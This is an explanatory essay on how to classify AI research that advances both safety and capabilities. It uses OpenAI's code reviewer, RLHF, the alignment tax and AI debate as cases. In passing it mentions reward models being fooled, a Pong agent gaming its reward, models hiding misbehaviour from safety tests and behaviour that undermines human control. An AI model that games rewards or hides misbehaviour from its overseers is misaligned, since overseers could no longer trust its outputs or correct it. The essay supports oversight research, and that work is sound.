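# Classifying AI research as safety or capabilities work when it serves both

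## What the two labels mean and why the sorting matters

People who worry about the dangers of AI commonly divide AI research into two kinds. Safety research is meant to reduce the harm AI systems may cause. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at a broad range of tasks. Much research does both, and there is no agreed way to label it.

One example of work that serves both purposes is the code reviewer that OpenAI trained in 2025 as part of Codex, its system for writing software. The reviewer reads proposed changes to a codebase, called pull requests, and comments on the mistakes it finds. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a safety measure. AI systems produce more code than people can check carefully, so severe bugs, accidental or deliberate, could go unnoticed, and an automated reviewer is one layer of defence.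 The reviewer is also a popular product. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

Safety researchers can describe the reviewer as oversight that works in practice, the people who sell Codex can describe it as a better coding tool, and both would be right. Does work like this count as safety research, capabilities research, or some share of each, and on what basis should we decide?

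Such work is usually called dual-use research. In the dispute over labels, the term means research whose results advance both safety and general capabilities. It also has an older meaning, which appears in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks. In that sense, it means science that can help people but that someone could misuse to hurt them. A capability externality is a special case of the first meaning, where the gain in general capabilities is a side effect of work aimed at safety. The gain has to be general. A reviewer that could spot only one kind of security flaw would make software safer without making Codex much better at anything.

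Not everyone regards the overlap as a problem. In *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide written partly for capabilities researchers, it is an opportunity, with project areas to choose from. (Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend.)

### Intent, content and effect

People label research by why the researchers did it, what the work consists of, or what it changes in the world, often without saying which. Each of these gives a different classification for the code reviewer.

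By intent it looks like safety research. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described the aim as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. But intent gets murkier at the level of single design decisions. The team accepted a reviewer that misses somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers switch off a tool that wastes their time. They wanted comments that maximise this quantity:

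P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The safety argument for this is sound, since a safeguard only protects people if someone uses it. But a product team with no interest in safety would plausibly have written the same formula, because "cost saved" covers both bugs that would have let an attacker in and bugs that would have annoyed a customer.

Going by content, the work looks much more like capabilities research. Trębacz and colleagues gave a model access to the whole codebase and let it run code, where earlier reviewers had mostly seen only the changed lines. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further. These are ordinary ways of making a coding model better at coding. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model set to different tasks, and the team expects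 the two to get more intelligent in parallel. But the label depends on how closely one describes the content, because the work is also verification, which safety researchers have studied for years. An earlier OpenAI system called CriticGPT, the subject of *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), came out of research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI outputs they could not judge well unaided. The researchers tested it on code partly because writing code is such an economically important use of AI.

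The reviewer's effects support both labels. It comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written ones. OpenAI credits it with averting several critical failures and protecting "high-value experiments". An AI laboratory that loses fewer experiments to bugs does its research faster, including capabilities research. These figures and claims all come from OpenAI. The figures show that programmers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how much harm the reviewer prevented or how much it sped anything up.

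Classifying research by intent, content or effect raises a different practical problem in each case. Intent is the easiest to establish at the start of a project, but also the easiest to claim falsely. An outsider can check content by reading the paper, but has to choose a level of description. Effect is presumably what most people in the dispute care about, but it is known last. Measuring it also requires guessing what would have happened without the research, which is the hard part of estimating a net differential effect (how far work advances safety relative to dangerous capabilities). Effects are also hard to predict, which is one reason the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks "safety" and "capabilities" describe AI systems better than they describe research.

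Theorists tend to define the two labels by the research's effects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes a developer's "capability frontier", the level of capability it has reached, from its "safety range", the level it could develop or deploy safely. Deployment is safe if and only if the range lies above the frontier. Technical safety research raises the range, and frontier AI research as a whole raises the frontier. Dual-use research would then raise both, so a result could advance safety and still leave the developer worse off if it raised the frontier more than the range. The definition is clear, but nobody can directly measure either level.

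### How developers build the systems

Much of the overlap comes from how developers make language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding tools. Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. This stage usually takes the most computing power.

A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it on additional data, either for a particular task or to make it more useful in general. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards the model's good outputs and penalises its bad ones. This makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that were rewarded. For some tasks, the reward can come from a simple check, such as whether a proof is correct. For others, developers train a second model, called a reward model,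 to score the outputs.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up most of post-training, the stage after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines post-training as refining a model's "capabilities and behaviour". Combining the two partly explains the dispute, because developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests at the same stage, and with the same tools, as they teach it to follow complicated ones.

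The code reviewer is an oversight tool, but it could feed directly into capabilities work, because a model that can find faults in code could serve as a reward model for a system learning to write code. Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping the two jobs apart. A check used in training can be over-sensitive and may have extra information about the task, while a reviewer for human programmers has to infer their intentions and earn their trust. They treat the shipped reviewer as a separate training task, but they also monitor how well it grades Codex's own output. The separation is therefore a design choice that a later team could make differently.

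Researchers compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. Some benchmarks are called safety benchmarks and others capability benchmarks, so the labelling problem also applies to the measurements.

### Who relies on the labels

Funders use the label to decide where money goes. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The organisers said they wanted to drive public and private investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities. The agenda's priorities range from tests for dangerous abilities to ways of making society more resilient. They include the reliability and security of AI agents (systems that act with some independence), where the agenda calls progress "as much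 an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". A funder who wanted safety to catch up with capabilities would want to know how much of the money goes to dual-use work like this, which advances both.

Companies use the labels to describe their own efforts. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) recalls OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Gan also cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Any such percentage requires a rule for classifying work like the code reviewer, because OpenAI could truthfully count the compute that trained it as either safety or product development.

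Some proposals would give the label legal force. Under the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the government could require AI companies to spend set percentages of their compute on outside customers and on safety research, leaving the rest for capabilities. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank IFP, would encourage companies that cross a risk threshold to move resources from the dangerous kinds of automated research to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wants the world to have the option of slowing frontier development so that alignment research can keep up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. All of these require someone to decide which research continues and which slows down. A company facing a quota would have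 a strong incentive to find safety value in work it had already planned.

Gan's economic model suggests that the overlap matters even when everyone labels honestly. In the model, a regulator fixes the share of compute for safety before knowing how productive safety research will be. Among the rules Gan simulated, committing early costs little unless safety work also advances capability. That spillover changes the cost of the rule, and therefore which allocations the regulator can afford. The numbers describe one hypothetical scenario, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

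The labels also matter for measuring whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think this might favour capabilities because safety is harder to measure. If a model hides its misbehaviour, researchers may not be able to tell whether a safety method has improved anything. They recommend that companies track the difference, for instance by testing AI systems on both kinds of research task, or by asking safety teams and pretraining teams how much AI speeds them up. The tests sort research by content, while the survey sorts it by team, which is roughly a stand-in for intent. The code reviewer would be hard to place in the survey, because its byline credits "the rest of the Codex team" but OpenAI published the work on its alignment blog. If enough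 work like this were counted as safety, the two kinds of research could appear to speed up together while safeguards fell behind.

People also use the labels less technically, to give or withhold credit. The forum user TW123 suspects that many arguments over whether a laboratory's alignment research is "real" are actually about whether the people doing it deserve praise. That seems right for a fair number of them, and it helps explain why the arguments get heated. But it doesn't help funders or regulators, who need to classify the research regardless of who deserves credit.

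### Whether there is a line to draw

*Alignment and capabilities*, a short forum exchange from the GPT-4 era, sets out two positions that still recur. The person who opened it finds the distinction between alignment and capabilities fuzzy, for two reasons. If alignment means getting an AI system to do what its programmer or user intends, then capability is part of it, because programmers intend their systems to be capable. They want a chess program to win, so one that wins more often is both more capable and more aligned. The second reason is that safety methods can also improve capabilities. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them, began as a safety proposal, and in an early OpenAI paper it also made image classification more accurate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer,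 seems to have made models more useful as well as better behaved. The questioner infers from this that if companies want aligned systems because they sell, alignment may be less neglected than its supporters believe.

In the main reply, a commenter denies that there is any fuzziness. The commenter writes that the people who coined the term "alignment" were worried about human extinction, and that in its original, strict sense it covers only methods that keep working once AI is far more capable than people and their organisations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, beats every human at chess but has no information that it runs on a computer someone could switch off. GPT-4 has a great deal of information about the world but makes unreliable plans. The commenter argues that keeping systems like these in line is no evidence that anyone could align one able to win against determined human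 opposition. The commenter also argues that capabilities research and strict alignment research can hardly be the same thing, since the first is going well and the second is not.

The chess argument is the weaker of the two arguments for the first position because it confuses a system's goal with how well the system achieves it. A poor chess program whose goal is to win already has the goal its programmer intended, and making it stronger adds only capability. Under the looser definition, work on a faster chip would count as alignment research, which most people who use the term would not accept. This objection doesn't apply to the argument from methods, which rests on the results of trying debate and RLHF.

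The strict definition has a different weakness in that nobody can yet apply it. Researchers can argue about whether a method would work on systems far beyond human ability, but they can't yet observe it. The reassurance that current systems are harmless is also out of date. Casper and Mindermann report that behaviour which undermines human control is now a major obstacle to safety testing in practice. The strict definition doesn't remove the overlap either. *What is the alignment problem?* points out that once AI systems can do hard tasks better than people, there will be strong economic pressure to put them in charge of valuable work, and misaligned systems would not do that work as intended. A method that met the strict definition would therefore be worth a great deal commercially, and it would probably lead companies to hand the work over sooner.

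The questioner agreed, with some reservations, that the line is fairly clear if alignment means preventing extinction. They then said that RLHF, most robustness techniques and prompting a model to reason step by step all seem to improve intent and capability together, and asked whether the commenter disagreed. The commenter did not claim to know, but recalled Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, saying that every such technique he knew of, including RLHF, stops working once an AI is capable enough. If Yudkowsky is right, RLHF does not count as alignment under that strict definition, however much it has improved the behaviour of present systems, but it still improves capabilities.

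## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF began as a safety project and became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, wanted to show that people could train an AI system by judging what it did. One critic later said the work was largely responsible for about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

### How the method works

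People can usually tell which of two summaries is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a tactful answer. RLHF turns such comparisons into a reward.

For language models, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, also called imitation learning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good answers written by people. Christiano thinks this step would have done nearly as well without the steps that follow. Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them.

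Developers fit the reward model to these rankings, so that the scores it gives two answers, r(A) and r(B), predict which one a person would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, and it works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

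In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher. The danger is that the reward model only approximates what people want. If training pushes hard enough, the language model will start producing answers that score well and that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

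r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.02, an answer that training has made a thousand times more likely loses about 0.14 points. The penalty can be larger for a long answer, which can easily become far more than a thousand times more likely because the change builds up word by word.

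### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning from comparisons, an idea already several years old, work at a much larger scale. Its introduction gives both a safety motive and a capabilities motive for the work. The safety motive was the worry that AI systems would pursue goals that differ from ours. The capabilities motive was that many useful tasks have no well-defined reward, which limited what anyone could do with reinforcement learning.

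The trained systems controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Contractors took three to five seconds over each choice. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a system trained on the true reward. The Atari results were less consistent, even with 5,500 comparisons. The method equalled or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but in Qbert it never got past the first level when the feedback came from people.

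The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to specify with a hand-written reward. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

The low cost of these experiments mattered as much as the backflip. Christiano has since said that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgement was too expensive to train on. In these experiments people judged less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run needed about $36 of human labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 of computing.

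They also had trouble with an imperfect reward model. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on for a very long time. Collecting new comparisons as the behaviour changed helped to prevent this. The same failure could matter much more in a system whose mistakes are harder for people to see.

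### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI then applied the method to language models, first to summarise text and later to follow instructions of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained from GPT-3, its large language model of 2020. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

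The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At every size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. They chose the largest InstructGPT over the largest GPT-3 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of instructions being followed.

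That smaller lead suggests that some of the gain was elicitation, meaning that training brought out abilities GPT-3 already had. A skilled user could have got part of the same gain by prompting. But most customers are not skilled at prompting, so a model that does what they ask is a better model for them.

InstructGPT was also somewhat safer than GPT-3. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be offensive. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. This pattern makes sense because the contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in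 the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation was its tendency to follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" defines an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Under that definition, usefulness is part of alignment, so the finding that labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time counts as an alignment result. Someone who defines safety as reducing harm would give more weight to the results on invented facts and toxicity, which are less impressive.

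RLHF also made the models worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning the performance a developer gives up for a better-aligned model. The scores below are for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, but the rows use different scales.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
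| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the results when the researchers kept training the model to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original data during reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the lost performance, and the contractors liked the answers about as much as before. In tests on the smallest model, raising the penalty for drift did not restore the scores, even at 100 times the usual strength, and the reward model rated the answers lower.

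The remedy was less complete than the table suggests. When prompts included no worked examples, RLHF cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and the added data raised it only to 15.2. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.8, so RLHF wasn't the only kind of training that caused this loss.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted the alignment tax to be low because developers might otherwise choose a more capable model that was less aligned. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, yet the method pleased customers more than making the model a hundred times larger did. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. They present this as a lesson for alignment research, but a company that only wanted a better product could have drawn the same lesson.

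### Christiano's defence

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was trained with RLHF and became very popular. In 2023 Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, published a defence of his work on the method. He had always expected simple RLHF to have problems, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of complicated actions and a system might behave well until it was strong enough to overpower its supervisors. But he thought researchers had to get the simple version working before they could make progress on these harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, also rely on learning from expensive human judgements, so nobody could try them properly while RLHF remained impractical. Researchers also needed a working system to do more than argue about how it would fail.

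This is a reasonable case for doing the work, and the Pong result is a small example of what he meant. It doesn't show that the benefits outweighed the harms, and most of the dispute has been about the harms.

Christiano argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' profits, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more valuable over time, but thought that by then others would have had plenty of reason to develop it themselves. More generally, he expected incidental capability gains from safety research to make up a small part of total progress, since safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He made a rough guess that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

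The InstructGPT results count somewhat against the claim about imitation. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a model of the same size with only supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time. This shows that people noticed the difference, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the answers were, so "nearly as well" could still be true in commercial terms.

Christiano's general argument gives a sensible starting estimate, but it can't settle a particular case, because a small group can have a large effect if it removes a bottleneck. He accepted that the details of a case could overturn his expectation, but he didn't think his critics had looked at the details realistically.

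He did not think progress on RLHF was automatically good, or automatically progress on alignment. He thought researchers who improve it should be able to explain which important failure their work addresses. He was keen to see work on rare but disastrous mistakes, for example, and on tasks where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right. By that standard, a paper that made a chatbot's answers more pleasant would need some further argument to count as safety research, even if it used the same algorithm as a paper that exposed a hidden failure.

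### The $10 billion estimate

One commenter replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The commenter estimated that this led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities and attributed most of it to RLHF, arguing that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano disputed that last step. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use when most people had no idea how good language models had become. He thought the public would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, and that a chatbot trained by imitating good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

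OpenAI released text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and later text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement, while another commenter had found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than the supervised version. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between versions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. One commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and had reportedly been trained without RLHF. But that report was an outsider's guess, and others blamed poor supervised training for the behavior. I would not put much weight on either side's examples.

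Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about the amount of money than about its consequences. The commenter put total AI investment for 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, counting companies' internal spending. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. He guessed that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the $10 billion seemed more likely than most AI investment to go towards very powerful systems.

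These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF deserves half the credit, the commenter's minimum, they fall to between half a week and two weeks on Christiano's figures and four to eight weeks on the commenter's. They are guesses based on other guesses, but they are more informative than the dollar figure. They also don't account for ChatGPT drawing more companies into the race and possibly making AI harder to regulate, which worried the commenter at least as much.

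The physicist Michael Nielsen made a broader criticism. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he admired Christiano's willingness to examine his own record but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much the work would speed up AI development. In his view, practical alignment work accelerates AI by making it more attractive to investors and governments. He argued again in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much well-intentioned alignment work hastens catastrophic capabilities. This objection applies whether or not RLHF beats imitation, because any method that makes AI systems behave acceptably would have the same effect. It would therefore also count against some very good safety research, and it doesn't establish how large the acceleration is compared with the reduction in risk.

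### Would someone else have built it?

Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and was harmful if they wouldn't have, because it then caused the acceleration.

Christiano answered that most research has its effect by making something happen sooner or in a different form, since almost every discovery would eventually have been made anyway. He added that if his work did cause some acceleration, that is a downside to weigh against the benefits, and it doesn't by itself make the work harmful overall.

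The dilemma also treats the two sides of the ledger differently. Suppose the work brought RLHF forward by T years. Let S be the safety value of having it a year earlier, and C the harm done by the faster progress that comes with it. Then, roughly,

net effect = T × (S − C)

If others were about to build RLHF anyway, T is close to zero, and so are the safety benefit and the harm. If nobody else would have built it for a decade, T is large, and the researchers deserve credit for ten years of benefits and blame for ten years of harm. Whether the work was good or bad depends on whether S is larger than C, and T affects only how much it mattered.

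Defenders of RLHF have to follow the same rule. The first commenter recalled safety researchers arguing that their RLHF work was valuable because it might not otherwise happen. Anyone who argues this can't also dismiss the commercial effects by saying they would have happened anyway.

The two claims are consistent if S and C were large at different times. Christiano said that his team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important. If so, the early work gave safety researchers a head start with little downside, and companies would have developed the method anyway by the time it was worth a lot of money. This is the best version of his case, and it depends on two historical facts.

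One question is how soon companies would have developed RLHF otherwise. Christiano and colleagues cited studies of learning from human ratings or rankings going back to 2011, so the basic idea was already available. Christiano also thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. The first commenter was unconvinced, because Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety and because no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF training by then, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Someone would probably have built RLHF eventually, but how much later is very uncertain.

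The other is what safety researchers did with the head start. Christiano had expected the next methods, such as debate, to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but they needed models roughly 100 times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. Christiano conceded that this was the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact. It lowers S for the early years, the years his case relies on.

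### RLHF in current training

RLHF is still a normal part of post-training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same three stages that Ouyang and colleagues used, but explains that in production, developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies. Some developers now use direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Others use AI models to supply some of the comparisons.

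RLHF is no longer the main source of new abilities, however. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents is now reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The guide presents RLHF as an alignment method and the newer approach as a capabilities method. This division matches how developers mostly use them today, but it would be a poor rule for classifying research. It would classify all of InstructGPT as safety work, although the clearest improvement in those experiments was in how useful customers would find the model.

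The alignment tax also persists. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for post-training, includes an RLHF stage to make answers concise, helpful and harmless. When trained on an unfiltered set of prompts from a public preference dataset, the model got noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding. The weakness of the reward model persists too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, warns that reward models can be "flattered, padded, and fooled".

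The growth of a separate method for teaching reasoning and coding fits Christiano's argument that RLHF made systems more useful without adding much to the abilities that make them dangerous. But the harm his critics described came mainly through ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition in 2022 and 2023, and a later change in training methods can't undo it. We also can't infer from the continued use of RLHF how long companies would have taken to develop it alone, since they had OpenAI's published papers to work from.

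## Oversight methods that must also be competitive

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, but nobody could reliably check a million lines of complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) uses that example to show what supervising future AI systems might involve.

Scalable oversight methods aim to help people with such judgements. The researchers who design these methods usually also want AI developers to be willing to use them. This competitiveness requirement pushes the research towards methods that also make AI systems more capable.

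### The alignment tax

The alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues measured was a drop in test scores, but the term covers any extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Yudkowsky came up with the idea and Christiano popularised it. An entry on the forum LessWrong describes two extremes. With no tax, a system loses no performance by being aligned, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, it loses all of its performance.

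Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, divides the burden of aligning a model into three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the model worse at something customers want. A development tax is the money, computing and staff time spent aligning the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. That is well above the 2% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for computing, presumably because it includes researchers' time and contractors' pay. The delay for GPT-3 was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, his team could do the same work in about three months by reusing much of the data and code.

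Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the three extra answers make the tax 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which would be right if the four answers came on top of an ordinary one.) The tax can also be negative. Leike thought most of OpenAI's customers would probably prefer InstructGPT to a pretrained model of similar size, even if the pretrained model used much more computing per answer.

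In 2017 Christiano pointed out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet, so what matters is how much a safe system gives up. He wanted safe systems to be as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means, and would call a method a success if the share of resources it needed fell towards zero as AI systems became more powerful. Part of his reasoning was that if safe systems are less efficient, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk, and only coordination between companies and countries could prevent that. He thought society could bear some loss of efficiency, known as an *alignment tax*, but that a higher tax would make the coordination harder. The EA Forum's entry on the term lists two approaches that he distinguishes: finding ways to pay the tax and doing research to reduce it.

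*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) splits the competitiveness requirement in two. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

A proposal can meet one requirement and fail the other. In imitative amplification, one of the 11 proposals, a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. Each round should make this team better, giving the model something better to imitate. Hubinger thought this could be training competitive for intellectual work, though probably not for fine motor control. But it would not be performance competitive if some problems need a flash of insight that no team of people could reproduce by breaking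 the problem into parts.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the same division but calls the first part implementation competitiveness. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* also considers the date when a method is ready. For example, a method that trains the best available AI systems to have human values might be cheap and perform very well, but still be ready too late because it is hard to get right.

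### From better judgement to more capable systems

There is a simple argument that competitive oversight research will also be capabilities research. A safety method protects people only if developers use it, and they will use it only if it adds little overhead and the resulting system performs well. Developers have trouble training AI systems on tasks that people can't judge, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell which outputs to reward. An oversight method that improves people's judgement therefore also provides a better reward. If the method is competitive, developers can use it to train systems on tasks that were previously out of reach.

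Richard Ngo says in *Defining alignment research* that scalable oversight can catch misbehaviour, but will probably also become important for producing high-quality training data, as people find it harder to label AI outputs correctly without help.

A method that makes a judge more accurate may not improve a model trained on the judge's verdicts. A judge can be good at picking the better of two ordinary answers and still give a poor reward, because training can find answers that fool it, as happens with reward models in RLHF. An experiment showing that a method helps a judge is therefore weaker evidence of a capability gain than one in which a model is trained on the judge's verdicts.

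### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue with each other. Two systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

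For instance, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or hear every argument, because if both debaters are good, the line of argument they choose is evidence about all the others.

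Counting the prime numbers below some enormous number shows how much work this can save. Alice states the total and the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her overall total is wrong, one of the half totals must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes about n splits, so the judge does some addition and one test instead of testing 2ⁿ numbers.

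In complexity theory terms, the judge works in polynomial time, which roughly means that the judge's calculations stay manageable as the problem grows. If the debaters play perfectly, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a judge who checks single answers can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and no trained system plays perfectly.

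They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole image. Each claimed it was a particular digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to support their claims. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, and debate raised this to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The gains were smaller when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. Accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

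This experiment measured how well a poorly informed judge could extract the truth from two well-informed debaters, one of whom was lying. The researchers assigned the other debater to argue for the correct digit, so the system already contained the right answer and would not be a practical way to classify images. People sometimes misread the result as a capability gain because debate made image classification more accurate.

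Irving and colleagues wanted debate to be competitive, and they hoped that fully trained debaters would be about as strong as systems trained without safety measures. They pointed out that a trained system could answer users directly, without holding a debate each time. But they worried that a model might need extra capacity to argue well, which would make it weaker than a model of the same size that only answered questions. Developers would then be less likely to use debate. One of their replies was that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think. If that is correct, training for debate would improve the system's reasoning, which would make debate more competitive but would also make it capabilities research.

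*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) later tested debate with language models and real arguments. The questions were about science-fiction stories, and each had one correct and one wrong answer. Debaters, who could read the story, argued for three rounds before a judge who could not. They could quote passages, which a tool checked against the text. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks it questions.

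| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

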